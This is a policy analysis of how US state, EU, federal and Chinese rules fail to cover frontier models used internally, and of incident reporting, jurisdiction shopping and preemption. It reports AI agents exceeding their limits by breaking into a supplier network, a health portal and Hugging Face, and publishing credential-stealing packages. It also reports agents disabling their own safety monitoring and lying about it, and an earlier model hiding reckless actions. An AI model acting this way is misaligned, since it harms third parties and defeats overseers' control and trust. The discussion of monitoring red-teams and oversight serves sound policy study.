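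Mythos Preview passed a check of its behaviour before Anthropic's staff could use it, but Anthropic ran the check itself. *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, from the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), describes a new 24-hour review that came before wider use of the model as an agent. IST reports that, according to Anthropic, the most concerning behaviour appeared only afterwards, in monitored internal use. Nearly all the severe incidents involved versions earlier than the one Anthropic announced.

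Anthropic wrote in the *Claude Mythos Preview System Card* that employees used the model broadly because it seemed more reliable than any before it. They often gave it more access than earlier models, with less human involvement. In rare cases, it took reckless measures to finish a difficult task, and earlier versions of it sometimes seemed to hide that they had done so.

The episode complicates the arguments both for and against a gate before internal use. A day of testing did not reveal the worst behaviour, and an outside tester given the same day would probably have missed it too. A longer wait might have helped, but internal use exposed the problem, so keeping the model from staff could have delayed the discovery. An outsider might have been more useful a few weeks later, in questioning whether a model that seemed reliable should get more access with less supervision.

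### California and New York

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines "deploy" as making a frontier model available to a third party. A company therefore doesn't have to publish a transparency report for a model that only its employees use. The bill also exempts giving a model to outsiders mainly so that they can evaluate it, which is sensible because a company can then invite testers in early without having to publish anything.

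Other clauses do cover internal use. In its published safety framework, a large developer must describe how it manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model evades human oversight, and how it protects unreleased weights from theft. It must also explain how it reviews its risk assessments when deciding whether to release a model or "use it extensively internally". Every three months, it must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use.

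These duties are loose. The law does not define "extensively", and Kwon and Casper point out that it could refer to how long staff use the model, how much they use it, how many other systems they connect it to, or how far they rely on its work. A company can replace the three-month interval with "another reasonable schedule" if it tells the office in writing. The duty covers only assessments the company has made, so a company that assesses less has less to send. The office receives a summary without the underlying test data, and Kwon and Casper find no mechanism in the law for checking the summary.

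New York's RAISE Act has almost the same provisions on internal use. The disclosure statements that large developers must renew every two years will show New York which companies to ask, but not which models their staff are using. Kwon and Casper read the act as having no counterpart to California's protection for employees who report dangers. Such protection matters more for internal models than for public ones, because employees may be the only people who know about the internal ones.

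An earlier version of SB 53 would have required public disclosures about internal models. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, the legislature replaced that requirement with the confidential summaries in the September 2025 amendments. The same amendments removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, so an outside tester who sees something alarming inside a company lacks the protection that some of its employees have.

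The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups objected even to the confidential summaries. They called the quarterly schedule unnecessary and warned that criminals or foreign adversaries might get hold of the reports. The committee thought the summaries particularly important because the most serious risks may emerge well before release. The security concern is reasonable, since a detailed account of an unreleased model's weaknesses would help a thief. That is a reason to limit who reads the report and to store it safely, but it does not explain why the state's own officials should get only a summary.

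### "For own use" in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act treats AI models and AI systems separately. A model is the trained network, while a system is a model together with the software, tools and permissions that let it do a job. The Act applies to anyone who puts a system into service in the EU, and its definition of "putting into service" includes supplying a system "for own use". Pistillo concludes that the Act plausibly covers a system a developer gives only to its own staff in Europe. The Act may also cover a system staff run elsewhere, if colleagues in Europe use what it produces.

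The EU AI Act's duties to test frontier models and report on them fall on companies that place a model "on the market". The clause that sets the Act's scope mentions putting systems into service, but not putting general-purpose models into service. Pistillo connects internal use to these duties through Recital 97 in the Act's preamble, under which a model counts as placed on the market once its developer has built it into its own system and put that system into service. Employees rarely use a frontier model without connecting it to tools, so most serious internal use would meet this description.

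Under an exception in the same recital, the duties do not apply when a company uses its own model for "purely internal processes" that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A model that sorts the company's invoices fits this exception well, but one that writes the training code for its next product arguably does not, because the product depends on that work, though the boundary remains untested.

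Two research exemptions also complicate the question. One covers research, testing and development before a model is put into service, so it ends when real use begins. The other covers models and systems developed and put into service for the "sole purpose" of scientific research. Developers might want to claim this second exemption for automated AI research, but the preamble distinguishes scientific research from research aimed at products.

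Pistillo bases the boundary on a similar distinction in the EU's chemicals regulation. The regulation defines scientific research as work under controlled conditions with less than a tonne of a substance a year, while product research includes trials in a pilot plant and improvements to production. By analogy, a small model that researchers deliberately train to misbehave so that they can study it would be exempt, but a model that helps a company use its chips more efficiently would not. Pistillo acknowledges that the comparison has limits, since a project as large as the Large Hadron Collider can still be scientific, and a discovery made out of curiosity may end up in next year's product.

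Kwon and Casper agree that the Act would cover most internal use, but say that the Commission would mainly see the company's general safety framework. The detailed model report, with test results and descriptions of the model's abilities, is due only when a company places a model on the market. These two conclusions are hard to reconcile, because if building a model into an internal system places it on the market, the detailed report should be due as well.

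The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* describes it as uncertain whether the Act applies to purely internal models. It also mentions a view that the Act's duties begin when a company starts developing a model for sale in Europe, although the Commission can enforce them only after launch. A company that wants to disclose little can choose the narrower reading until the Commission or a court rejects it.

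### Heron from January to June

Suppose Heron's maker has offices in San Francisco, New York and Dublin, and finishes training the model in January 2027. By then the RAISE Act is in force. Suppose too that Congress has passed AIREA, the Senate bill for compulsory federal testing. Heron exceeds the compute threshold in each of these laws, and its maker exceeds the revenue threshold in the two state laws.

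| 2027 | At the company | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU AI Act and Code | AIREA, if passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | Staff test Heron; 50 researchers in San Francisco start using it | No report yet | Probably out of scope | In scope if a model headed for the EU market counts from the start | Nothing unless the Energy Department asks |
| February | Staff retrain it daily and connect it to new tools | No report unless the company's own criteria call for one | Probably out of scope | As in January | As in January |
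| March | 600 engineers in all three offices use it | Confidential summary of January's assessment | Disclosure statement; then confidential summaries | Arguably in scope through use in Dublin | As in January |
| May | Heron agents break into a supplier's network; nobody is hurt | Probably no incident report | Probably none, if read like SB 53 | Incident report likely if Heron is in scope | As in January |
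| June | Public release | Public transparency report | Public transparency report | Detailed model report | No release unless the company has supplied what the department requested |

For five months, nobody outside the company has to examine Heron. AIREA comes closest to requiring it, because developers must supply materials on request whether or not they release anything. But the bill defines "deploy" as giving access to a model outside the developer's custody, so its ban on deployment cannot apply to Heron until June. Kwon and Casper conclude that the ban provides no means of enforcement against a purely internal model. The bill's daily fine might still deter a company from refusing a request for materials, but the department would first have to know enough to make the request.

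All three gaps that Kwon and Casper describe appear in this example. First, the laws' scope is unclear. For example, California's law doesn't define "extensively", and the EU's exceptions are disputed. Second, the laws require assessments at fixed moments, although staff may change a model every day. Third, officials can't ask for documents about a model they don't know exists.

The fixed assessments become a problem as early as February, because the summary that reaches California at the end of March may describe a model that has since changed. SB 53 and the RAISE Act let the company set its own criteria for when a change to a model requires new disclosures. The EU Code is more specific and lists additional tools and more computing power at the time of use as possible reasons to update a model report. But the company must update the report only when it has reasonable grounds to believe that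 the change has "materially undermined" its earlier case for safety.

A company can honestly follow a rule to report material changes and still never report a large one. Say a model called Heron scores 40% in January on a test of laboratory troubleshooting, and each weekly update adds one percentage point. The company counts a gain of five points as material. If staff compare each version with the previous one, no update qualifies, even though the score reaches 60% after 20 weeks. If they compare each version with the last one they fully assessed, the fifth update triggers a new assessment. Rules about the marginal risk of open models fail in the same way when each release becomes the baseline for the next.

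Changing the baseline would take little work and would not require the company to reveal anything. But it would not help with changes that no test measures, such as connecting Heron to a second AI system that can launch training runs. To cover those changes, the rule has to list the new permission as a reason for review.

A more basic problem is that regulators may not know an internal model exists. Once a company releases a model, customers complain about it, researchers probe it and journalists write about it, so an official can learn of a danger even if the company files nothing. An internal model produces no such signals. In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps inspectors at nuclear plants, and drug companies submit trial protocols before testing a compound on people. Kwon and Casper cite both as examples of how regulators can see a risky activity before any product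 reaches the market. Neither state law gives AI regulators anything comparable, and New York's list of companies provides only some of the information they would need.

### Incident reports as a backstop

Officials who cannot observe ordinary internal use might at least learn of it when something goes wrong. A series of incidents in 2026 involving OpenAI's agents offers evidence on whether they do. In May, agents uploaded hundreds of packages to RubyGems, a site where programmers share code, and some of the packages tried to steal users' credentials. In June, an agent broke into an Australian government health portal. The attack on Hugging Face followed in July.

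OpenAI told the public and the European Commission's AI Office about the July incident, according to LawAI. It did not report the RubyGems incident to the office, and has not said whether it reported the Australian one. Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) that Australia's government learned of the breach only in September. By mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents, but most dated from May or June.

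This is partly because the EU AI Act defines a "serious incident" in terms that suit physical products. The incident must lead to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental-rights obligations, or serious harm to property or the environment. Hugging Face is not critical infrastructure under EU law, and lawyers usually take "property" here to mean physical objects. The Commission's guidelines and the EU Code add serious cybersecurity breaches, which would cover the July attack, but neither is binding.

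Even the July report may have depended on luck. About 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents involved took part in the attack. The model mainly responsible was an internal one that OpenAI said it did not intend to release, but some of the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released on 9 July, during the incident. LawAI argues that Sol brought the incident within the Act, and that a proper report then had to include the internal model. On this reading, the internal model could not have triggered the duty to report by itself, so the same attack might have gone unreported without Sol.

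According to LawAI, California's reporting duty will often miss incidents like the one in July. Three of the four kinds of "critical safety incident" require serious harm to have already happened, so even the theft of an unreleased model's weights is reportable only if someone dies or is injured. The fourth requires no harm. It covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows "materially increased catastrophic risk".

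OpenAI disclosed a case in October that resembles the fourth kind. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reported that agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and that one then falsely denied it. OpenAI said this could be "benign" over-persistence, but that it had no satisfying explanation. Whether a company must report such a case to California depends on how much the risk has increased, and the company makes that judgement first.

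LawAI wants California to base reporting on observable events instead of such judgements. A company would have to report any theft of unreleased weights, autonomous cyberattack by a model or circumvention of its controls, whether or not harm followed. The duty would apply to all of a frontier developer's general-purpose models, including those still in training or below the compute threshold. The state could then require the company to hand over records, examine the systems with the help of outside experts and order the company to investigate particular questions.

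These changes would have covered the Hugging Face attack but would not have prevented it, because companies report incidents only after they happen. A company can also report only what its own monitoring detects, so LawAI adds a duty to maintain reasonable procedures for detecting incidents. This is meant to stop companies from reducing their reporting by looking less carefully.

### Risk reports and invited reviewers

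Companies can send officials a risk report before an incident occurs. Maheshwari and colleagues propose a single format for these reports that would satisfy SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU Code. Whenever a company gave staff a substantially more capable or riskier model, it would have to argue in a new report that this use was safe. To limit the work, the company could usually concentrate on its most capable or most dangerous internal model. It would share details about possible misuse by employees with regulators in confidence.

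LawAI would go further and replace California's summaries with quarterly reports on each category of catastrophic risk and on the automation of AI research. If a risk rose substantially above the last reported level, the company would have 24 hours to tell the state. This would handle February's changes to Heron better than a fixed schedule does, but only if the company noticed the rise.

The developer would still write these reports about itself, so their value depends on whether someone able to contradict it reads them. Anthropic already publishes risk reports, and METR reviewed part of one in October 2026 in *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from its models pursuing goals of their own was low. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the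 models were not yet capable enough to cause such harm. It gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training.

METR criticized the report's reasoning, calling the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment," and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. Examples withheld from the public version led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than outsiders could have known.

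An independent reviewer who sees confidential material can therefore judge a company's safeguards differently from someone who sees only the published evidence. A California official who received only a summary would have been in the same position as the public. But METR's review appeared three months after the date it assessed, and METR could not make Anthropic change anything. The review's central finding will also go out of date, since a risk that is low because models are weak will rise as they improve.

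OpenAI let two outside researchers, from METR and the nonprofit Redwood Research, spend three weeks testing how it monitored its internal agents, with deep access to its systems. METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026) reported several gaps, including that OpenAI did not monitor reinforcement learning runs when the work began. OpenAI has since extended its monitoring to every such run for its most capable models. A summary or incident report would probably not have exposed that gap, because OpenAI would have had to know about it and choose to mention it.

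In November, OpenAI announced in *Managing frontier AI risk* that it now requires a review before a model moves from research to staff use, and another before release. This is close to the check that the laws lack, but it is company policy and does not require outside approval. If OpenAI includes these reviews in the framework it publishes under SB 53, California could penalise it for skipping one, at least until the company changed the framework.

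### Where a gate could go

METR argues for looking at models before release because of the risks of theft, misuse by employees and loss of control, which exist even when a model has no customers. Kwon and Casper add that if the law concentrates on public release, a company has one more reason to keep its most capable models inside, where outsiders know least about them. They argue that an internal model comparable to a public one should face the same security and safety requirements. Companies already follow those requirements for the models they sell, so much of the work would be familiar.

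The main objection to reviewing internal models is that it would slow research. If staff change a model every day and outside testers need 30 days for each version, the version they test will be a month old by the time they finish. Safety researchers also need early access, partly to find faults such as those in Mythos Preview. A country that delayed its developers might also fall behind one that did not.

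The other difficulty is that development and use overlap. When Heron writes code for its successor, it does useful work for the company, and the engineers who read the code also learn about Heron's faults. If a law counted all such activity as use, it would cover ordinary experiments. But exempting development would exempt nearly everything a company does with its best model. OpenAI's new policy suggests that a company can still draw a workable line between research and staff use. Legislators would find this harder, because their line would also have to bind companies that would prefer a different one.

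Kwon and Casper suggest avoiding the words "research" and "deployment". A review could instead begin when staff rely on a model for important work, connect it to sensitive systems or run it with reduced safeguards. These triggers are closely tied to the danger, but an outsider would struggle to check whether a company had reached one. Kwon and Casper also mention a limit on the total computation staff use to run a model, which is easier to audit but a weaker indicator of the danger.

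Running a model takes about two operations per parameter for every token, so a model that uses 500 billion parameters needs about 10^12 operations per token. If the law allowed 10^23 operations of internal use before review, staff could process about 100 billion tokens. A pilot group of 50 people each using a million tokens a day would take more than five years to reach that limit. If 1,000 employees each ran agents that used 50 million tokens a day, they would reach it in two days. Small experiments could therefore continue without review, while mass use would trigger it almost at once. The limit would miss a single agent with access to something dangerous, so the law would also need a rule about permissions.

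Neither trigger covers evaluations such as the one that led to the Hugging Face attack. For those, containment and continuous monitoring matter more than approval, and an outside inspector can check both without examining every version of the model. Kwon and Casper suggest that companies keep auditable records of changes, tests and incidents, and that regulators get periodic access for inspection. This would be much less disruptive than a 30-day review, but it requires inspectors who can understand what they see and be trusted with the company's secrets. Governments already have such inspectors in banking and nuclear power.

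Regulators would also need a penalty that worked on a model the public had never seen. Kwon and Casper list one option, barring a company from releasing new products until it shows that its internal use complied with the rules. Every large developer eventually has a product to sell, so the threat would matter even for models it meant to keep internal. Officials would still have to find out about the violation, most likely from an employee.

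## Do developers choose lenient jurisdictions?

Most frontier AI laws apply where a developer's customers are, and customers are much harder to move than offices and computers, so a developer gains little by relocating. Large developers have threatened to leave strict jurisdictions, kept products out of them and refused to sign their codes. In most documented cases, though, the stated reason was privacy, copyright, competition law or energy, not outside review of a model's safety.

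### Four places that can decide which law applies

A jurisdiction can claim authority over a developer that has its head office, trains its models, sells them or has users there. Suppose Heron's maker has its head office in one country and rents a data centre in another, and neither regulates frontier models. In February 2027, the company starts selling online access to the model in California, New York and the EU.

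The laws in California, New York and the EU also apply to developers based elsewhere. California's SB 53 defines a frontier developer by the model it trains, wherever the training happens. New York's RAISE Act covers large developers that deploy a frontier model in the state, so they have to file their disclosure statements there. The EU AI Act covers anyone who places a general-purpose model on the European market, including companies from outside the EU, according to the scope clause reproduced by the Emerging Technology Observatory. Those companies must also appoint a representative inside the EU before launch, as set out in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 54 Authorised Representatives of Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*.

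Moving the head office or the training run to a third country would not change any of this. Leaving a market would, but the developer would lose its sales there. If the EU's rules cost Heron's maker $10 million a year and Europeans accounted for $200 million of its $800 million in revenue, leaving would save the company $10 million but lose it $200 million in sales. If the EU instead regulated only models trained on its territory, the company could save the same $10 million by renting computers elsewhere, perhaps at no extra cost.

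Copyright law shows how weak a rule can be when it applies only where a model is trained. The picture agency Getty Images sued Stability AI in London but dropped its claim about training during the 2025 trial because it lacked evidence that the training had taken place in Britain. The EU AI Act had already addressed this problem. Under one of its recitals, a developer selling in Europe needs a policy for complying with EU copyright law wherever it trained the model.

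The location of users is harder to determine. If Heron's maker blocked European customers, some would disguise their location and use it anyway. A consultancy in Brazil might also use Heron to write a report for a client in Germany. The Act can cover such use, but its testing duties apply only to models placed on the EU market. Under Commission guidelines, if a developer clearly excludes the EU, a company that builds the model into a European product takes over the developer's duties. Officials can easily find that company, but it may know little about how the developer trained or tested the model.

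### Products that reached Europe late

Several well-known AI products arrived in the EU months after their American launch, or never arrived.

| Product | What happened in the EU | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| Google's Bard chatbot | Launched in July 2023, two months after a release in 180 countries | Privacy: the Irish data regulator wanted more information |
| Meta's AI assistant | Paused in June 2024, launched in March 2025 | Privacy: a dispute over training on Europeans' posts |
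| Apple Intelligence on iPhones | Launched in spring 2025, about five months after the US | Competition law: duties to open Apple's devices to rivals |
| Meta's multimodal Llama models | Withheld from July 2024 | "Unpredictable" regulation, which press reports linked to privacy law |

No company cited a safety test as the reason for its delay, and the EU did not require one at the time. The Act's duties for frontier models began in August 2025, after every decision in the table. Companies may also have had reasons they didn't state, and withholding a product can put pressure on governments because annoyed customers complain to them. Still, the delays are poor evidence that developers avoid safety review.

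Anthropic's Mythos is a closer case. European institutions wanted to examine the model in spring 2026 because of its hacking ability. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, OpenAI offered the European Commission access to a new model of its own, while Anthropic declined a meeting with members of the European Parliament and the EU's cybersecurity agency, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. A Commission spokesman said the EU would secure access, if needed, once its powers began in August. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* later reported that Anthropic had offered the cybersecurity agency access.

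Anthropic was restricting Mythos everywhere at the time, so it was not singling out Europe because of European rules. But European officials had to rely on the company's cooperation, and a developer can still make them do so by keeping a model off general sale.

### Refusing to sign the EU Code

Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign the EU Code of Practice. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the EU's AI Act. His objection covered the whole Code, including the safety chapter, which provides for independent evaluators, so the case at least partly involves outside review.

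xAI drew a clearer line. It signed the safety and security chapter and refused the chapters on transparency and copyright, calling the copyright provisions an over-reach. It therefore accepted the part of the Code that provides for outside testing. A count of companies that "rejected" the Code in whole or in part would put xAI beside Meta, although on safety review they made opposite choices.

By refusing to sign the Code of Practice, Meta gave up a convenient way to prove that it complies with the EU AI Act, but it has more room to argue about what compliance involves. The Act still binds companies that don't sign, and Article 55 leaves the Commission to assess whether their alternatives are adequate. This could mean more scrutiny, because officials have to judge a custom arrangement, or less outside testing, because only the Code calls for independent evaluators.

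Chinese developers were not among the Code's first signatories in August 2025. They also did not sign a separate European code on labelling AI-generated content, which about 190 organisations had signed a year later, according to Huxiu's *欧盟的“有条件需要”* (2026), a commentary on a Chinese business site. Meta did sign the labelling code. That code involves no safety testing, so not signing it is weak evidence of a company's attitude to review.

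### Threats to leave and data centres abroad

Safety regulation prompted two of the best-known threats to leave. In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company would stop operating in Europe if it could not comply with the AI Act, which was still a draft. Within days he said it had no plans to leave. In August 2024 OpenAI warned that SB 1047, a California bill requiring yearly outside audits, could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of the state. Scott Wiener, the bill's author, replied that leaving would achieve nothing, because the bill covered companies doing business in California wherever their offices were.

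As Wiener said, SB 1047 would have applied to OpenAI even if it left California, but the threat to leave could still sway politicians. Governors care about jobs and income tax, and the state would lose both if a company moved away. Newsom vetoed the bill, so nobody found out whether OpenAI would have left. It stayed after he signed the milder SB 53.

Other talk of leaving California had different causes. In 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI executives had discussed moving because state officials might block the company's conversion into a more conventional business. OpenAI denied having such a plan, and California's attorney general later announced that the company had committed to staying. When Elon Musk said in 2024 that he would move SpaceX's headquarters to Texas, he cited a California law about schoolchildren's gender identity. He did not object to AI regulation in general,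 and publicly supported SB 1047 a few weeks later.

Data centres abroad are even weaker evidence that developers choose lenient jurisdictions. OpenAI announced large projects in the United Arab Emirates and Norway in 2025. It chose northern Norway for its hydropower and cool climate. Norway adopts most EU market rules, so it is an unlikely choice for a company seeking lax regulation. The Emirates offered energy and capital, but the project there depended on American export licences for its chips. Those licences came with security conditions, so building there brought additional American controls.

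The location of a data centre can still matter for review. Inspectors from the EU or California have no right to enter a data centre in Abu Dhabi to check how the company protects its model weights. Regulators can demand documents about security there, but they would have to trust much of what the company tells them.

### The AI Office since August 2026

During the first year of the Act's rules for general-purpose models, the Commission's AI Office relied mostly on cooperation, with mixed results. In March 2026, an official complained that larger developers were hesitant to share information, including a training data summary that the law already required (Bertuzzi, 2026, *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance*).

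The Office's enforcement powers began on 2 August. In *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), the European Commission announced channels for complaints and whistleblowers, a panel of 60 independent experts, and a lead scientific adviser for model testing. The Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. More than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received them, according to *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026).

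Most of these requests were not mainly about safety. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the Commission asked the 30 or so companies about copyright, and asked some developers of the most advanced models about safety. Those developers had to explain how they prevented people or AI systems from stealing a model, how they monitored its use, how much access they gave outside evaluators and what they did with outsiders' safety recommendations. A company that ignores a first request gets a second, and risks a fine if it ignores that too.

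The Commission then turned to the summer's break-ins by AI agents. On 11 September its spokesman said that it could restrict, withdraw or recall models "in extreme cases". *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) considers this the Commission's first public mention of a recall in connection with particular incidents. According to reports in October, the AI Office had sent formal requests to OpenAI and Anthropic after judging the documents they had volunteered insufficient. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) adds that lawyers doubt whether the Act covers these incidents, because it exempts research and testing before a model enters the market. If they are right, a company can avoid the Act during testing without moving to another jurisdiction.

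According to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, the Commission asked both companies in November for more information on how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. In an open letter, civil society groups, researchers and two members of the European Parliament urged the Commission to go further and use evaluations, fines and removal from the market. They also pointed out that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, such as how much compute they used.

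All this activity is weak evidence about developers without a European office, since OpenAI and Anthropic both have one in Dublin. Asian companies received requests in August, but the Commission did not name them, so outsiders cannot tell whether Moonshot or Z.ai received one or answered it. Mätzler says in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Office now expects foreign developers to have appointed a representative. His firm sells that service, but the Act does require a representative. The Act deliberately waives this requirement for open-source models without systemic risk, including many smaller Chinese models.

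A developer with no staff or assets in Europe might ignore a fine. There is a precedent in privacy law. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek told Italy's data protection authority that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The authority ordered it to stop processing Italians' data. Berlin's data protection commissioner later asked Apple and Google to consider blocking the app, as The Washington Times reported that June. DeepSeek did cooperate with Italy's competition authority, which closed a separate case in January 2026 after the company promised clearer warnings about false answers.

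The AI Office could pressure app stores, cloud companies and European customers in the same way. Siemens, for example, is building Alibaba's Qwen models into its software, and it can't ignore a letter from the AI Office. None of these measures would do much about weights that people have already downloaded.

The Office is also small. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, counted 36 people in the unit responsible, or about one for each company that received a request. The Commission reported over 40 people in the safety unit, out of more than 140 in the whole Office. The nonprofit Pour Demain recommended at least 160 for supervising general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. A company that wants less scrutiny may not need a lenient jurisdiction if the strict one has too few staff to examine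 it.

### China's gate for public services

Unlike the United States and the EU, China requires a chatbot to be checked before its public launch. Under rules in force since August 2023, a company offering the Chinese public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion must carry out a security assessment and file the service with the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China. The company submits its assessment, blocked keywords and test questions. Officials also put questions to the model and can refuse to complete the filing until the answers satisfy them. By the end of 2024, 302 services had completed the process.

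A technical standard from February 2024, which a national standard has since replaced, lists the 31 risks that the assessment covers, in five groups. The first group covers violations of "core socialist values", such as inciting people to subvert state power or damaging the country's image. The others cover discrimination, commercial misconduct, infringement of people's rights, and unreliable answers in sensitive fields such as medicine. The company needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. When at least 1,000 of them are sampled at random, at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a set of questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of a set it should answer.

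These tests check what a model says and hardly measure what it can do. Heron could pass by giving approved answers on politics and declining the forbidden questions. Nobody would need to run a 25-day laboratory trial or check whether a criminal could remove Heron's refusals. A Chinese government-backed safety framework from September 2025 covers catastrophic risks such as loss of control and help with weapons, but it is guidance, and a company does not have to satisfy it to get a filing.

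The Chinese rules also apply according to where a service is offered. They deliberately exempt research and services that are not open to the public in mainland China, so a Chinese developer that sells a model only abroad does not have to go through the approval process. For Europeans and Americans, a Chinese model's domestic approval, if it has one, is therefore not a substitute for a safety review.

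### A race to lower standards or the spread of strict ones

One theory predicts that when companies can choose among jurisdictions, governments will race to the bottom. Each weakens its rules to attract or keep companies, which puts pressure on the next to do the same. CSIS's *DeepSeek* reports that European officials feared something like this after DeepSeek's success in early 2025. They told CSIS that companies might cut corners on basic safeguards to release similar small models as fast as possible.

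The opposing theory is that the strictest large market sets the standard for everyone. The political scientist David Vogel called this the California effect, after the state's car emission rules, and the legal scholar Anu Bradford later described a Brussels effect. Bradford argues that the Brussels effect requires a large market, a regulator able to enforce strict rules, customers who can't easily move out of the regulator's reach, and a product that is cheaper to make in one version than in several.

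Some AI rules meet the last condition and others don't. A developer usually trains one model for the whole world, so when it runs a test that Europe requires, it also learns something about the model Americans get. Companies can easily vary features and data policies by country, as they did with the delayed launches. Reports to the AI Office are confidential, so their contents need not reach anyone outside Europe.

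A country's strict rules can affect more users abroad if a developer complies by changing the model itself than if it adds a filter on its own servers. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, trained its R1 model to avoid topics such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square killings. Because this behaviour was in the model's weights, it also reached users not subject to Chinese law, and the American company Perplexity had to retrain its copy to remove it.

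The evidence so far modestly supports the idea that strict rules on safety review spread. Most of the large American developers signed the EU Code, and xAI signed the chapter relevant to safety review. OpenAI reported the Hugging Face break-in to the AI Office even though California's law did not cover it. But many signatories were already inviting outside testers before the Code existed, so it may not have changed their practices much. Bradford's condition that the regulator be capable is also in doubt, because the responsible unit has about 40 people.

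There is little sign that developers seek out the jurisdiction with the weakest law. There are clearer signs that governments compete to relax their rules. Newsom vetoed the stricter California bill, and New York cut back its act to resemble California's. The EU postponed its rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, until December 2027, though it did not change the duties for frontier models. In these cases, companies got weaker or later rules without having to move.

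Customers can switch to models from another jurisdiction even when developers do not relocate. Huxiu describes European companies switching to Chinese open-weight models because they are cheaper and because US export controls took Anthropic's Fable offline in June. One software company, Lindy, cut the cost of running its models by about 95% when it replaced Claude with a DeepSeek model. These companies switched for price and reliability, apparently not for leniency. The effect on review may still be the same, because work moves from models whose developers invite outside testers to models that outsiders often examine only after release.

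## Should federal law displace state AI laws?

A company that dislikes a state's safety law can ask Congress or the president to get rid of it instead of leaving the state. When federal law displaces state law, it is called preemption. The White House and Republican leaders in Congress have pursued preemption since the spring of 2025 but have not yet removed any frontier AI laws.

SB 53 and the RAISE Act require companies to disclose their safety work and report incidents, but neither requires them to let outsiders test a model before release. Displacing these laws without a replacement would therefore deprive the public of a good deal of information but very little outside review. The main bill of 2026 would add outside audits that neither law requires. It would also stop states from requiring their own audits or tests, which may be the larger loss because Illinois and California have been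 moving toward such requirements.

### What can override a state law

The US Constitution makes federal law supreme over state law. Congress can displace ("preempt") state law either expressly, by writing into a statute that states may not regulate a subject, or by implication. Courts find implied preemption when Congress has regulated a subject so fully that it left the states no room, when nobody can obey both laws, or when the state law obstructs what Congress was trying to do.

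The CyberWire's *Policy Deep Dive* lists three Supreme Court cases on whether federal law displaces state law. In *Arizona v. United States* (2012), the Court relied on broad federal power over immigration to block parts of an Arizona law. In *Virginia Uranium v. Warren* (2019), it let Virginia keep a ban on uranium mining because the federal atomic energy statute did not cover mining. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), it let a patient sue a drug company under Vermont law over a label that federal regulators had approved. The regulators had declared that their approval ruled out such lawsuits, but the Court did not defer to them.

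Implied preemption is a weak argument against state frontier AI laws because Congress has passed no comparable statute that they could conflict with. A company can both take part in the voluntary testing under the June 2026 order and comply with SB 53.

If Congress won't pass a law displacing state AI laws, the president has three weaker tools. One is a Justice Department lawsuit against a state, which has to persuade a judge that the state's law violates the Constitution or an existing federal statute. The department might argue that the law burdens trade between states. That argument became harder to win in 2023, when the Supreme Court upheld a California ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs, even though farmers in other states raised nearly all the pigs it affected.

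The president can also attach conditions to federal money, within the discretion Congress has allowed, but a state can refuse the money and keep its law. Finally, the president can ask agencies to issue rules that override state law, but an agency can issue such rules only on subjects Congress has put under its authority.

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy group, has contested every federal move to preempt state AI laws since December 2025. It argues that neither a president nor an agency can erase those laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). EPIC is right that an order cannot cancel a state statute. But a president could still get the same result by winning in court, and a state that fears losing money may weaken its law without being told to.

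### The moratorium of 2025

In May 2025 the House of Representatives voted 215 to 214 to pass a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes the ban as covering laws that "limit," "restrict" or "regulate" AI models, AI systems or automated decisions. The Senate's version used federal funding to pressure states instead of prohibiting the laws directly.

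The two versions threatened state laws on developers' transparency, consumer protection, children's online safety, the government's own use of AI and the harms of AI-generated content (ARI, 2025). Most of these laws have nothing to do with dangerous abilities in frontier models, which helps explain why so many different groups opposed the ban.

The moratorium fits the charge that developers wanted to avoid oversight better than any other attempt at preemption, because it would have removed state safety duties without adding federal ones. It could also have blocked SB 53 and the RAISE Act before they took effect, since Newsom had not yet signed SB 53 and the RAISE Act had only just passed New York's legislature.

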